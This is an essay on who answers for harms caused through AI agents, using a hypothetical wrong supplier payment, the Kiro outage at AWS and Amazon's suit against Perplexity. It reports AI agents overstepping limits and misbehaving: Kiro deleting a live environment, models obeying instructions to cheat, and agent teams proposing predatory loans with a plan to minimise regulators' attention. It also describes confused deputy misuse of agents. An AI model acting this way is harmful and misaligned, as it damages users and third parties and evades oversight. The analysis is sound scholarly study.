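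Suppose the firm reacts to the lost £40,000 by requiring one of the administrators to approve every change of bank details. She gets 300 requests a day, each showing an account number and an approval button but not the supplier's letter. She will be recorded as the approver of the next wrong payment. If she instead had 10 requests a day, with the letter attached and a rule that nothing happens until she has telephoned the supplier, it would be fair to ask her why she approved the change. Her responsibility depends on what she could see and whether she could have stopped the change in time, and working close to the machine does not by itself excuse her.

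### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about a case where this distinction matters. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported an interruption in mid-December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their costs. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

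Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the *Financial Times* that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

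The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Rosner-Uddin's sources said that AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. Amazon called this entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*) that the second event had happened outside AWS, in another part of Amazon. A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) relays press reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was again a user's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

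The two accounts of the December interruption differ less than their tone suggests. In both, an agent was working with an engineer's permissions, which were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only why nothing stopped the deletion, not why anyone, or anything, would choose to delete a working environment to fix a fault in it.

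"User error" is also vague about who made the error. It could mean the engineer who ran Kiro, or whoever gave that engineer's role its permissions. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do. A senior AWS employee told Rosner-Uddin that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", and a second reviewer might well have objected to deleting the environment. Medsker and Virmani therefore go too far when they call this a clear moral crumple zone, in which Amazon designated a human as responsible for a failure "that no human could have prevented". Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. Introducing that safeguard was the company's responsibility, so its absence in December was not mainly the engineer's fault.

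Giving an agent the operator's permissions is also a choice. In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than the engineer who runs it.

### Answering for someone else without being at fault

If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parent normally apologises and offers to pay, even if she was supervising him properly. The neighbour would think it strange if she said she had done nothing wrong and told him to talk to the child. This is vicarious responsibility, which means answering for someone else's act without being at fault. The best-known legal version is an employer's liability for what staff do at work.

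The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1968 that liability, unlike guilt, can pass from one person to another. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parent owes the neighbour a new one, and perhaps an explanation, but nobody should think worse of her. Vicarious responsibility therefore does not help a manager who wants someone to blame, but it can help a supplier or customer who would otherwise bear a financial loss she had no part in causing.

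Making a blameless party pay can be justified when that party chose to have others act for it and takes the benefit when things go well. It also decides how much checking to do, so it can reduce the risk or insure against it. If it could keep the gains and leave the losses with strangers, it would have little reason to be careful about whom or what it appoints. These reasons respond to the concern that the rule simply picks whoever has money.

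These reasons apply to the firm that uses the payments agent, and hardly at all to Dana. She gets the same salary however fast the firm clears its backlog, and she has no say in how the finance department sets up its agents. The same is true of the administrators on svc-finance. Vicarious responsibility explains how someone can answer for acts that were not her own, but it falls on the party that profits from the arrangement and can change it. That party is often not the account holder, so vicarious responsibility does not justify the account-holder rule in general.

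It is less clear that a firm can be liable for an AI agent's act as it would be for an employee's. An employer's liability usually depends on a wrong by the employee, and on the standard view an AI agent cannot commit a wrong, so the firm would have no wrong to answer for. But if the firm therefore paid nothing, its victims would be worse off because it had replaced a clerk with a program, which is hard to defend. It seems more sensible to ask whether the act would have been wrong if a person had done it. People already reason like this about dogs, whose owners apologise for bites although the dogs are not guilty.

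### The confused deputy

Someone can also misuse an account's authority without stealing or borrowing the credential. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use authority that they lack themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. A user with no right to touch those records named the billing file as the place for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

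The payments agent was in a similar position. The finance system checked the permissions of svc-finance, but not whether the other company's agent, which could not change the records itself, was entitled to ask for the change. Language models may be especially prone to this because they receive both instructions and information as ordinary text, so a sentence in a supplier's letter can look like an instruction.

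A confused deputy problem can arise without anyone trying to get round the firm's permissions. The other company's agent may simply have garbled a harmless query. The account-holder argument works poorly here even if the holder satisfies every premise. If svc-finance had a single careful owner who knew the general risks and kept its key secret, she would have had no lapse to explain. It is better to ask who allowed the payments agent to take requests from outside the firm without checking what the requester was entitled to ask for.

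That person may control only one side of the exchange. Reid and colleagues describe a "federated" setting, in which several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and no single organisation can govern the whole environment. The firm can stop its payments agent from acting on outside requests, but it cannot inspect or correct the agent that sends them.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

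Courts have begun to decide who acts when an agent uses a customer's account. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can enter users' password-protected Amazon accounts and buy things at their direction. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) accused the company of deliberately hiding the agent from it. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. When Amazon sued, Insurance Journal (2025) reported Perplexity's reply that credentials stay on the user's device and never reach its servers.

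Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. The parties disagreed about whose authorisation counts. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

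Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about lent accounts. Power Ventures had used people's Facebook accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box, walks into the bank with a shotgun, and expects the bank to let him back in after throwing him out. On this view, an account holder can let someone else use her account, but the platform can still refuse that person access.

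At the hearing on Perplexity's appeal, according to Stockopedia, one of the judges suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key and Perplexity might then be entering Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit took a different view and lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court held the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the Act. The users, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon, through their own computers. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

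The court ruled only on who "accesses" a computer under this law, which is much narrower than the account-holder rule. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as through a claim for damages. If the assistant bought 40 kettles when the customer had asked for one, the ruling would not settle who should pay for them. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. He also reads it as inviting close scrutiny of what the makers of agents do behind the scenes, because at some undefined point a maker would become the one who acts.

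Amazon has pursued both arguments. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If Perplexity's servers do more of the work than the court believed, it is harder to argue that only the users had access.

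Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant that shops for its users. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon notified customers who sent Muse to the shop that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The customers' agreement is the third premise of the account-holder argument, and Amazon has the signed terms to support it. Yet Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and it sued Perplexity, although the customers had accepted the terms.

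## The problem of many hands

If the account holder does not automatically answer for the lost £40,000, the firm has to look at everyone who had a part in losing it. Suppose that four people did:

- Dana asked her assistant agent to clear the backlog of supplier queries.
- One of the administrators gave the payments agent the credential for svc-finance.
- A developer at the other company built its agent to pass on requests without checking them against the supplier's letter.
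- A finance manager approved the payments agent without requiring anyone to telephone a supplier before its bank details changed.

Each of the four did only a little, and each can point to the other three. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands when writing about government. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) criticizes writers on political ethics for tending to picture an official as someone who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. In a real government many officials contribute in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

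### Blaming the person at the top, or everybody

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that the two usual responses to the problem distort the idea of responsibility. One is hierarchical responsibility, under which the person highest in the chain of authority answers for the outcome. Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous set of student notes on the article, names Max Weber as an advocate of this view. According to the notes, Thompson objects that authority in politics seldom runs in a neat chain and that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible for whatever their subordinates do.

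Politicians also seem suspiciously willing to accept full responsibility. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a leader who does so typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often ends there. If the chief executive of Dana's firm wrote to the unpaid supplier and took full responsibility, nobody would believe that she had set up an agent badly, and she would almost certainly keep her job. The firm could then close the matter with svc-finance still in use. Her letter would still help the supplier, who needs one person to complain to and has no way of finding the right administrator.

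Under collective responsibility, either every member of the organisation is equally responsible or the organisation itself is. This ignores distinctions people ordinarily make. For example, an administrator who had warned her manager twice about svc-finance would be as much to blame as the manager who ignored her. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, does not object to fining organisations, since a fine can compensate victims and deter carelessness whether or not an organisation is a moral agent. He objects to fining only the organisation, because individual members bear the consequences and individual officials have to respond. The four people involved in the supplier payment also work for two companies, so anyone who blames the collective must first say which one.

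### Thompson's two criteria

Thompson instead holds individuals responsible for an outcome to the extent that they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He calls the first criterion causal and the second volitional.

The causal criterion only sets a threshold, which someone meets if the outcome would not have happened without what she did or failed to do. A great many people meet it, and meeting it does not make any of them responsible for the whole outcome. Thompson thinks that to single out the important causes, we have to ask who departed from what we expect of people in their position. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, he may still be one of its most important causes.

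Describing the outcome narrowly also makes responsibility easier to assign. It is hard to say that any one person lost the £40,000, but the manager left the payments agent free to change bank details without a phone call.

The volitional criterion is whether the person could have done otherwise. It can be met in part, so an official who knew half of what was going on, or who had only bad options, is less responsible. Thompson develops both criteria by examining the excuses that officials actually use.

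### The excuses

The administrator might say that if she had refused to share the credential, her colleague would have shared it. This is probably true, because organisations try to make their employees replaceable. But her colleague could have made the same excuse, and Thompson points out that if it works for one person it works for everyone, so nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore adopts a test from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the outcome would not have happened without it. The administrator's act passes this test, because without a colleague ready to share the credential, the payments agent would have got it only from her.

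The manager fails the same test if she says another department would have approved the agent anyway, and so does the developer if he says a competitor would have built the same thing. Dana's claim that any sensible clerk would have sent her request is different because, if true, it is evidence that the request was reasonable. She is still one of the causes, but she did nothing wrong.

The excuse can persuade people even where Thompson would reject it. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, find that people's judgements of a person's responsibility depend on how easily someone else could have taken that person's place. A better version of the excuse is that someone else would have done worse. According to Wikisum, Thompson's example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from somebody who would do more harm. The administrator could say something like this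 if her colleague had been about to give the agent the payroll password as well. She would be offering a justification for what she did, and the firm could check whether it was true.

"It wasn't my job" is a good excuse when the speaker's job is remote from the outcome. Dana can use it, since she answers queries and has nothing to do with bank details. The administrator can hardly say that guarding the credential was someone else's job, because she controlled who received it. The manager can fairly say that checking this particular payment was not her job, but approving the agent was, and the missing phone call was a fault in that approval.

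The developer can say that his agent only asked for the change and that the firm's agent made it. Thompson considers this kind of excuse in the case of political advisers. When a minister decides to follow an adviser's recommendation, that decision may relieve the adviser of responsibility, depending on how much influence the adviser had. But the excuse relies on somebody having made a decision between the recommendation and the action. If the payments agent does nearly everything that other agents ask of it, the developer's agent had almost total influence. The developer would have a much stronger case if the firm had told him that an employee reviewed every request.

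Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The developer could not have predicted that his agent would misread this letter, but he should have known that a language model reading thousands of letters would misread some of them. The manager may not have known that the payments agent ran on svc-finance, but she could have asked before approving it, and if she preferred not to ask, her ignorance doesn't excuse her. The administrator knew what the account could be used for, though she did not know how the agent would use it. Dana did not know that bank details were involved, and nobody would expect a clerk to find out which agents her assistant communicates with.

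According to Thompson, how much a person should have found out depends partly on how important the outcome is. The manager therefore needed to look more carefully into an agent that changes bank details than into the one that drafts monthly reports.

The last excuse is "I had no choice". Thompson recalls Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, even though circumstances limit his options. Officials who say they had no choice are usually in his position, so it is more useful to ask which alternatives they realistically had. If the manager ordered the administrator to share svc-finance, she could still have objected in writing or asked for an account with fewer permissions. If she did both and the manager overruled her, she deserves little blame.

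Suppose the board had told the manager to have agents working by the end of the quarter. Thompson says the regulators of deep-water drilling may have had to let the oil companies take greater risks, but had the authority to demand more spending on safety to match. Likewise, the manager may have had to approve the agent, but she could have required a phone call as a check. The developer may have had to build what the firm ordered, but he could have warned the firm that his agent did not check its own requests. Dana could say she had been told to clear the backlog by Friday, though she did so little wrong that she hardly needs the excuse.

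The manager has the weakest excuses, although she never touched the supplier's record and investigators who started from the log would probably have reached her last.

### When the blame does not add up to the harm

Thompson thinks that investigators can go much further in holding individuals responsible than they usually try to, but he admits that this approach has limits. After a major oil spill or a financial crisis, an inquiry can find everyone who made a mistake and blame each of them as much as they deserve, yet the disaster can still be out of all proportion to their mistakes. He later proposed giving named people the continuing duty to oversee how an organisation is designed, so that somebody is answerable for the next failure.

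The same could happen on a smaller scale at Dana's firm. If the payments agent had entered wrong details for 300 suppliers overnight, and the firm had owed each of them £40,000, it could have lost £12 million, even though the manager's omission would have been the same.

Some of this mismatch arises even when only one person is involved, because a small fault can cause a large harm. A driver who glances at her phone may hit nothing or may hit a bus queue, and few people would think the worse outcome means someone else must also be at fault. This is less of a problem for compensation, which can grow with the damage even if blame does not.

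In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility in a collective setting. This is narrower than Thompson's definition, under which the problem exists whenever it is difficult to identify who is responsible. Thompson's problem can therefore be a purely evidential gap, which better records might close. Under the 2015 definition, a firm that eventually traces the failure to the manager never had the problem, at least for the part of the failure that she answers for. That definition fits a normative gap, where everyone has a good excuse, much better.

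They distinguish several kinds of responsibility, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do, so a group can have a gap in one kind but not another. Philosophers have since proved results about when a group's way of making decisions must produce such gaps.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She argued that society was handing important functions to computers and losing accountability as it did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places her among the writers who focus on accountability or answerability, where others look mainly at liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as one of the co-authors, return to the four barriers that she described:

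- **Many hands.** Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to attribute moral responsibility for what it does.
- **Bugs.** Developers shrug off responsibility by suggesting that errors in software are unavoidable.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own and sell software while denying responsibility for the harm it does.

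All four could easily appear in the dispute over the supplier payment. The other company might say that language models sometimes make mistakes, and that its terms of service exclude liability for those mistakes. The manager might say that the agent did it.

If everyone knows that software has errors, or that language models misread letters, then everyone should have expected an error sooner or later. On Thompson's criteria, they therefore cannot use ignorance as an excuse. The argument from bugs may excuse the developer for the misreading itself, but not for failing to include a check that would have caught it.

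Blaming the computer has probably become easier since Nissenbaum wrote, because the payments agent can generate an apology and an account of what went wrong, which a payroll program from 1996 could not do.

### Whether AI adds anything to the problem

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems is really one of two older problems. His argument turns on what kind of agent an AI system is:

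1. The system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility. In that case, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective agent, the idea that people already use to hold companies responsible.
2. It might be a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility. The case then reduces to the problem of many hands.
3. It might not be a moral agent at all, and then too the case reduces to many hands.

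The second and third steps presumably assume that if the system cannot be responsible, only people can be, and that control is spread over so many people that none has enough to be responsible. The supplier payment fits this well, because Dana, the administrator, the developer and the manager each controlled one part of what happened, as officials do in a ministry.

In an earlier version of the paper, Llorca Albareda says that AI does give people new things to be responsible for, namely the huge databases and the criteria that developers use in training. AI systems also have a greater impact than other technologies because there are so many of them in so many places.

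The most serious objection is that a responsibility gap can arise when only one person is involved. An inventor might build a learning machine by herself and be its only user. If the machine changes its own rules and then does harm she could not have foreseen, Matthias's argument applies to her unchanged, because she has lost control of the machine. If the gap can arise in her case, the number of contributors can't be its source.

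Llorca Albareda could reply that no such inventor exists, because anyone who builds an agent today relies on a model that hundreds of people made from the writing of millions. That is a good reply about how companies make AI, but it does not show that the two problems are the same. If a large team made an unpredictable machine, its unpredictability and the size of the team would be separate obstacles to assigning responsibility.

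Another difference is that every link in Thompson's ministry is an official, and an inquiry can ask each of them what she knew and what else she could have done. The three links between Dana and the finance system are programs. An inquiry can examine their records and settings, but on the standard view they cannot be at fault, and their explanations may not be true. So even if the firm can divide the blame among the four people, it may still be unable to explain how a query became an instruction. Khomkhunsorn (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denying that AI creates a culpability gap but accepting that it creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

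### Whether people behave worse when they pass a task on

Many hands might also cause harm, if people take less care over work they hand to someone else. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to cheat through a machine than in person. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

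In the first experiment, with 597 people, the researchers assigned some at random to report the rolls themselves and others to have a machine do it. In the second, 801 people took part and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and the results were almost the same:

| How the participant reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
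| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People cheated more when they could be less exact about what the machine should do. Köbis and colleagues explain this by the discomfort of being dishonest, since someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say, even to herself, that she wants the machine to lie. This does not explain why people who wrote exact rules, and so had to state every false number, still cheated more than people who reported in person. The researchers had not expected that result.

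The 15% is less dramatic than it looks. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers in the die-roll reports, so the effect does not depend on which settings they counted as honest.

A dial is also an unusual way to give instructions. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as Dana did. They described about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, close to the figure for exact rules. They did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from other people. Köbis and colleagues found a small difference in a version about taxes, where any tax paid went to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9%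 of their income, compared with 85.0% for those who instructed a person.

Human and AI agents differed far more in how they responded to instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax version and 95% in the die-roll version. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison still matters for delegation chains because a chain of people offers several chances for somebody to refuse.

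It is harder to tell whether the participants *felt* less responsible. The researchers asked about moral emotions in all four main studies but could not clearly interpret the answers, so the idea that participants felt less responsible is inferred from what they did.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) describes an older study in which people could choose an agent to divide money on their behalf. They tended to choose the agents who would give the least away, and donations fell. All the agents in that study were human, so the effect does not require AI. But in the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Even a selfish player has some reason to contribute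 in such a game, which may explain the different result.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines how people respond when a language model makes their partner's decision. They behaved about as generously when the partner had chosen to delegate (0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour) as when the model had taken over at random (0.55). They also generally considered open delegation appropriate. At least in a laboratory game, people did not seem to see delegating a decision to a model as a way of dodging it.

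### Whether groups of agents behave worse than one

The problem could also arise among AI agents that pass tasks to one another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, compares teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, the most profitable answer was harmful. Ten involved giving business advice and drew on real cases brought by US regulators, and two involved writing software.

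Teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the business advice, ethics meant following the published principles that Anthropic trains its models on. A language model rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents were more likely to refuse the task, which earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

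Shen and colleagues report on a task in which a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, along with a compliance plan to minimise regulators' attention.

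The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent split each job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole job. Agents with broader roles sometimes did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Having agents review each other's work did not help much either. In a task to recommend news articles, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

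Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less when others who might act are present. They suggest each agent assumes ethics is someone else's responsibility. The transcripts also fit a simpler explanation, an assignment gap, in which the manager agent never included the ethical limits in the smaller tasks. In Dana's chain, one agent handles queries, another correspondence, and the third updates records, but none has the task of finding out whether the supplier wants new bank details.

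The choice of model mattered much more than the structure of the team. The study covered 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and structure made little difference. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between agents working alone and in teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for business advice, and from 0.154 to 0.007 for a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed at 0.142. The OpenAI models showed no general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

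## When a decision procedure leaves nobody responsible

Dana's firm might respond to the lost £40,000 by requiring two people to approve every large payment. If another wrong payment went out, the firm could ask both approvers why they had allowed it. But suppose they turned down a genuine invoice and the supplier had to lay off staff. Each approver could truthfully say that she had no power to get the invoice paid, because the other could have refused.

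Better records would not remove this excuse, because it comes from the rule for combining the two decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved that some such rules leave nobody responsible in certain cases. Their results depend on what they assume responsibility requires.

### Decisions as trees

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) models a decision as a tree. At each branching point, one agent (any decision-maker, human or not) chooses an option. That option leads either to another choice, by the same agent or a different one, or to an outcome. Every agent can see the choices made so far.

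An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This is a strict version of the old idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, because a strategy that needs somebody else's cooperation doesn't count.

We can find out who had such a strategy by working backwards from the outcomes. On its own turn, an agent can guarantee a result if at least one of its options leads to a point where it can still guarantee that result. On someone else's turn, every option must lead to such a point, because the agent cannot rely on the other to choose helpfully.

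Naumov and Tao apply this to American legislation. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. If Congress had rejected the bill at the start, only Congress would be responsible.

### A payment that needs two approvals

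Now suppose that the finance manager and one of the administrators must each approve or refuse a payment without seeing the other's choice. The firm pays only if both approve. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply the same test to simultaneous choices like these.

Suppose a firm pays an invoice only if two approvers both accept it. If they approve a fraudulent invoice, both are responsible, because either could have stopped the payment by refusing. But neither is responsible if both refuse a genuine invoice, because one approval would not have been enough to make the firm pay.

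The oddest case is the one in which the manager approves a genuine invoice and only the administrator refuses. Her refusal alone blocks the payment, yet nobody is responsible under this test. When she made her choice, approving would not have guaranteed payment, since the manager might have refused.

The firm could reduce the gap by having the manager choose first and showing her choice to the administrator:

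| What they do | Responsible if they choose at once | Responsible if the manager chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve, and the firm pays | Both | Both |
| The manager approves and the administrator refuses | Nobody | The administrator |
| The manager refuses | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row is empty because the manager's refusal ends the process. The administrator never gets to decide, and the manager could not have guaranteed the payment because the administrator might have blocked it.

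Jiang and Naumov discuss a much graver case with the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a clemency board and then the governor support it. Suppose the board turns down a prisoner who later proves innocent. The governor could not have overruled the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, so by this test neither is responsible for the execution. Requiring two approvals makes sense when the danger lies in approving, as with fraud, but refusing can also be dangerous.

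### Elected dictatorships

The firm might try to close the gap by sending every refused invoice to the head of finance, who can pay it anyway. She is then responsible whenever a genuine supplier goes unpaid. But this creates a gap in responsibility for fraudulent payments. If the manager and the administrator both approve a fraudulent invoice, neither could have been sure of stopping it, because a refusal would have sent it to the head of finance, who might have paid it. The head of finance isn't responsible either, since the invoice never reached her.

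Jiang and Naumov report a result by Naumov and Tao that a procedure has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path through it contains a point at which one agent can settle the matter either way, whatever the others do. The result covers procedures with several steps, including steps at which agents choose simultaneously, as long as everyone knows what happened at the earlier steps.

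The condition is sufficient because anyone who could have settled the matter either way could have brought about the opposite outcome, and so is responsible for the actual one. It is harder to see why the condition is also necessary. The appeal to the head of finance illustrates this, because it gives her the final say on some paths but not on the path where both colleagues approve.

"Elected" here means that earlier choices determine who will decide, though nobody has to vote. Suppose Dana sends each invoice to either the manager or the administrator, and whoever receives it decides alone. Nobody is a dictator from the start, because Dana cannot settle whether the firm pays and neither approver has any power over the other's invoices. But each invoice has one person who could have paid or refused it.

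The theorem applies to a firm that wants somebody to be responsible whichever way a decision goes. But firms often care about only one kind of mistake. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) counts a responsibility gap only where the outcome is harmful. If a firm regards wrong payments as harmful and late ones as only a nuisance, the ordinary rule of two approvals has no gap by that definition.

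Gaps are harder to spot in larger procedures. If 20 people each say yes or no, there are more than a million combinations of answers. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a compact formula describes the procedure, checking it for gaps belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists do not expect to solve efficiently. This is true even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

### When several people are responsible at once

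A procedure can also make two or more agents responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility, and they worry that it will lead to the psychological effect of the same name. Two people who approved the same fraudulent invoice, for example, can each blame the other, which they call a "circle of blame".

They prove that when agents take turns and can see everything, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. Suppose the manager can refuse an invoice outright or pass it to the administrator, who can pay or refuse. If the firm pays, both could have prevented it. To avoid such overlaps, people who act early may choose who decides, but they must leave that person with every option.

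With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator, able to control the outcome from the start. The early steps become a contest over who gets to decide, and in a finite two-player contest of this kind, one player can always force a win.

Putting one agent in charge does not always prevent diffusion of responsibility. Congress can decide whether any bill becomes law, because it can override a veto, but it still shares responsibility with the president when it fails to override one.

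The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote by paper ballot has neither diffusion nor a dictator. But with three or more voters, it avoids diffusion only because every outcome is a responsibility gap. No single voter can guarantee the result, so on their test nobody is responsible for it.

Mohsen and Naumov see shared responsibility as a safeguard. They say a procedure has "peer k-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. In their example, six factories take turns dumping one load of waste each. Each factory has access to two of three lakes, and four loads in one lake kill its fish. If one AI agent directs all six factories, only that agent can be responsible. If three AI agents direct two factories each, then whenever fish die, at least two of the agents could have prevented it. So if one agent malfunctions,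 or even tries to kill the fish, another can still save them.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents can achieve it too. In the factory example, two agents are enough if one directs the first three factories and the other directs the last three.

This seems a better way to think about the firm's two approvers. One careful approver is enough to stop a fraudulent payment, and stopping it matters more than any argument they might have afterwards. If both could have stopped it, neither is excused by the fact that the other could have too.

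### Whether the power to prevent harm is enough

Jiang and Naumov describe an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking the uncle's neck. In their model, the uncle is the only person responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could not have avoided it. The model holds him responsible even though he was trying to obey the law. Similarly, the chief executive of Dana's firm could have prevented every wrong payment by closing the finance department, but nobody would blame her for keeping it open.

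These examples suggest that a person can have the power to prevent harm without being to blame for it. The principle behind the test, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, was only that a person is *not* responsible if she could not have done otherwise. The formal papers turn this into a complete definition of responsibility.

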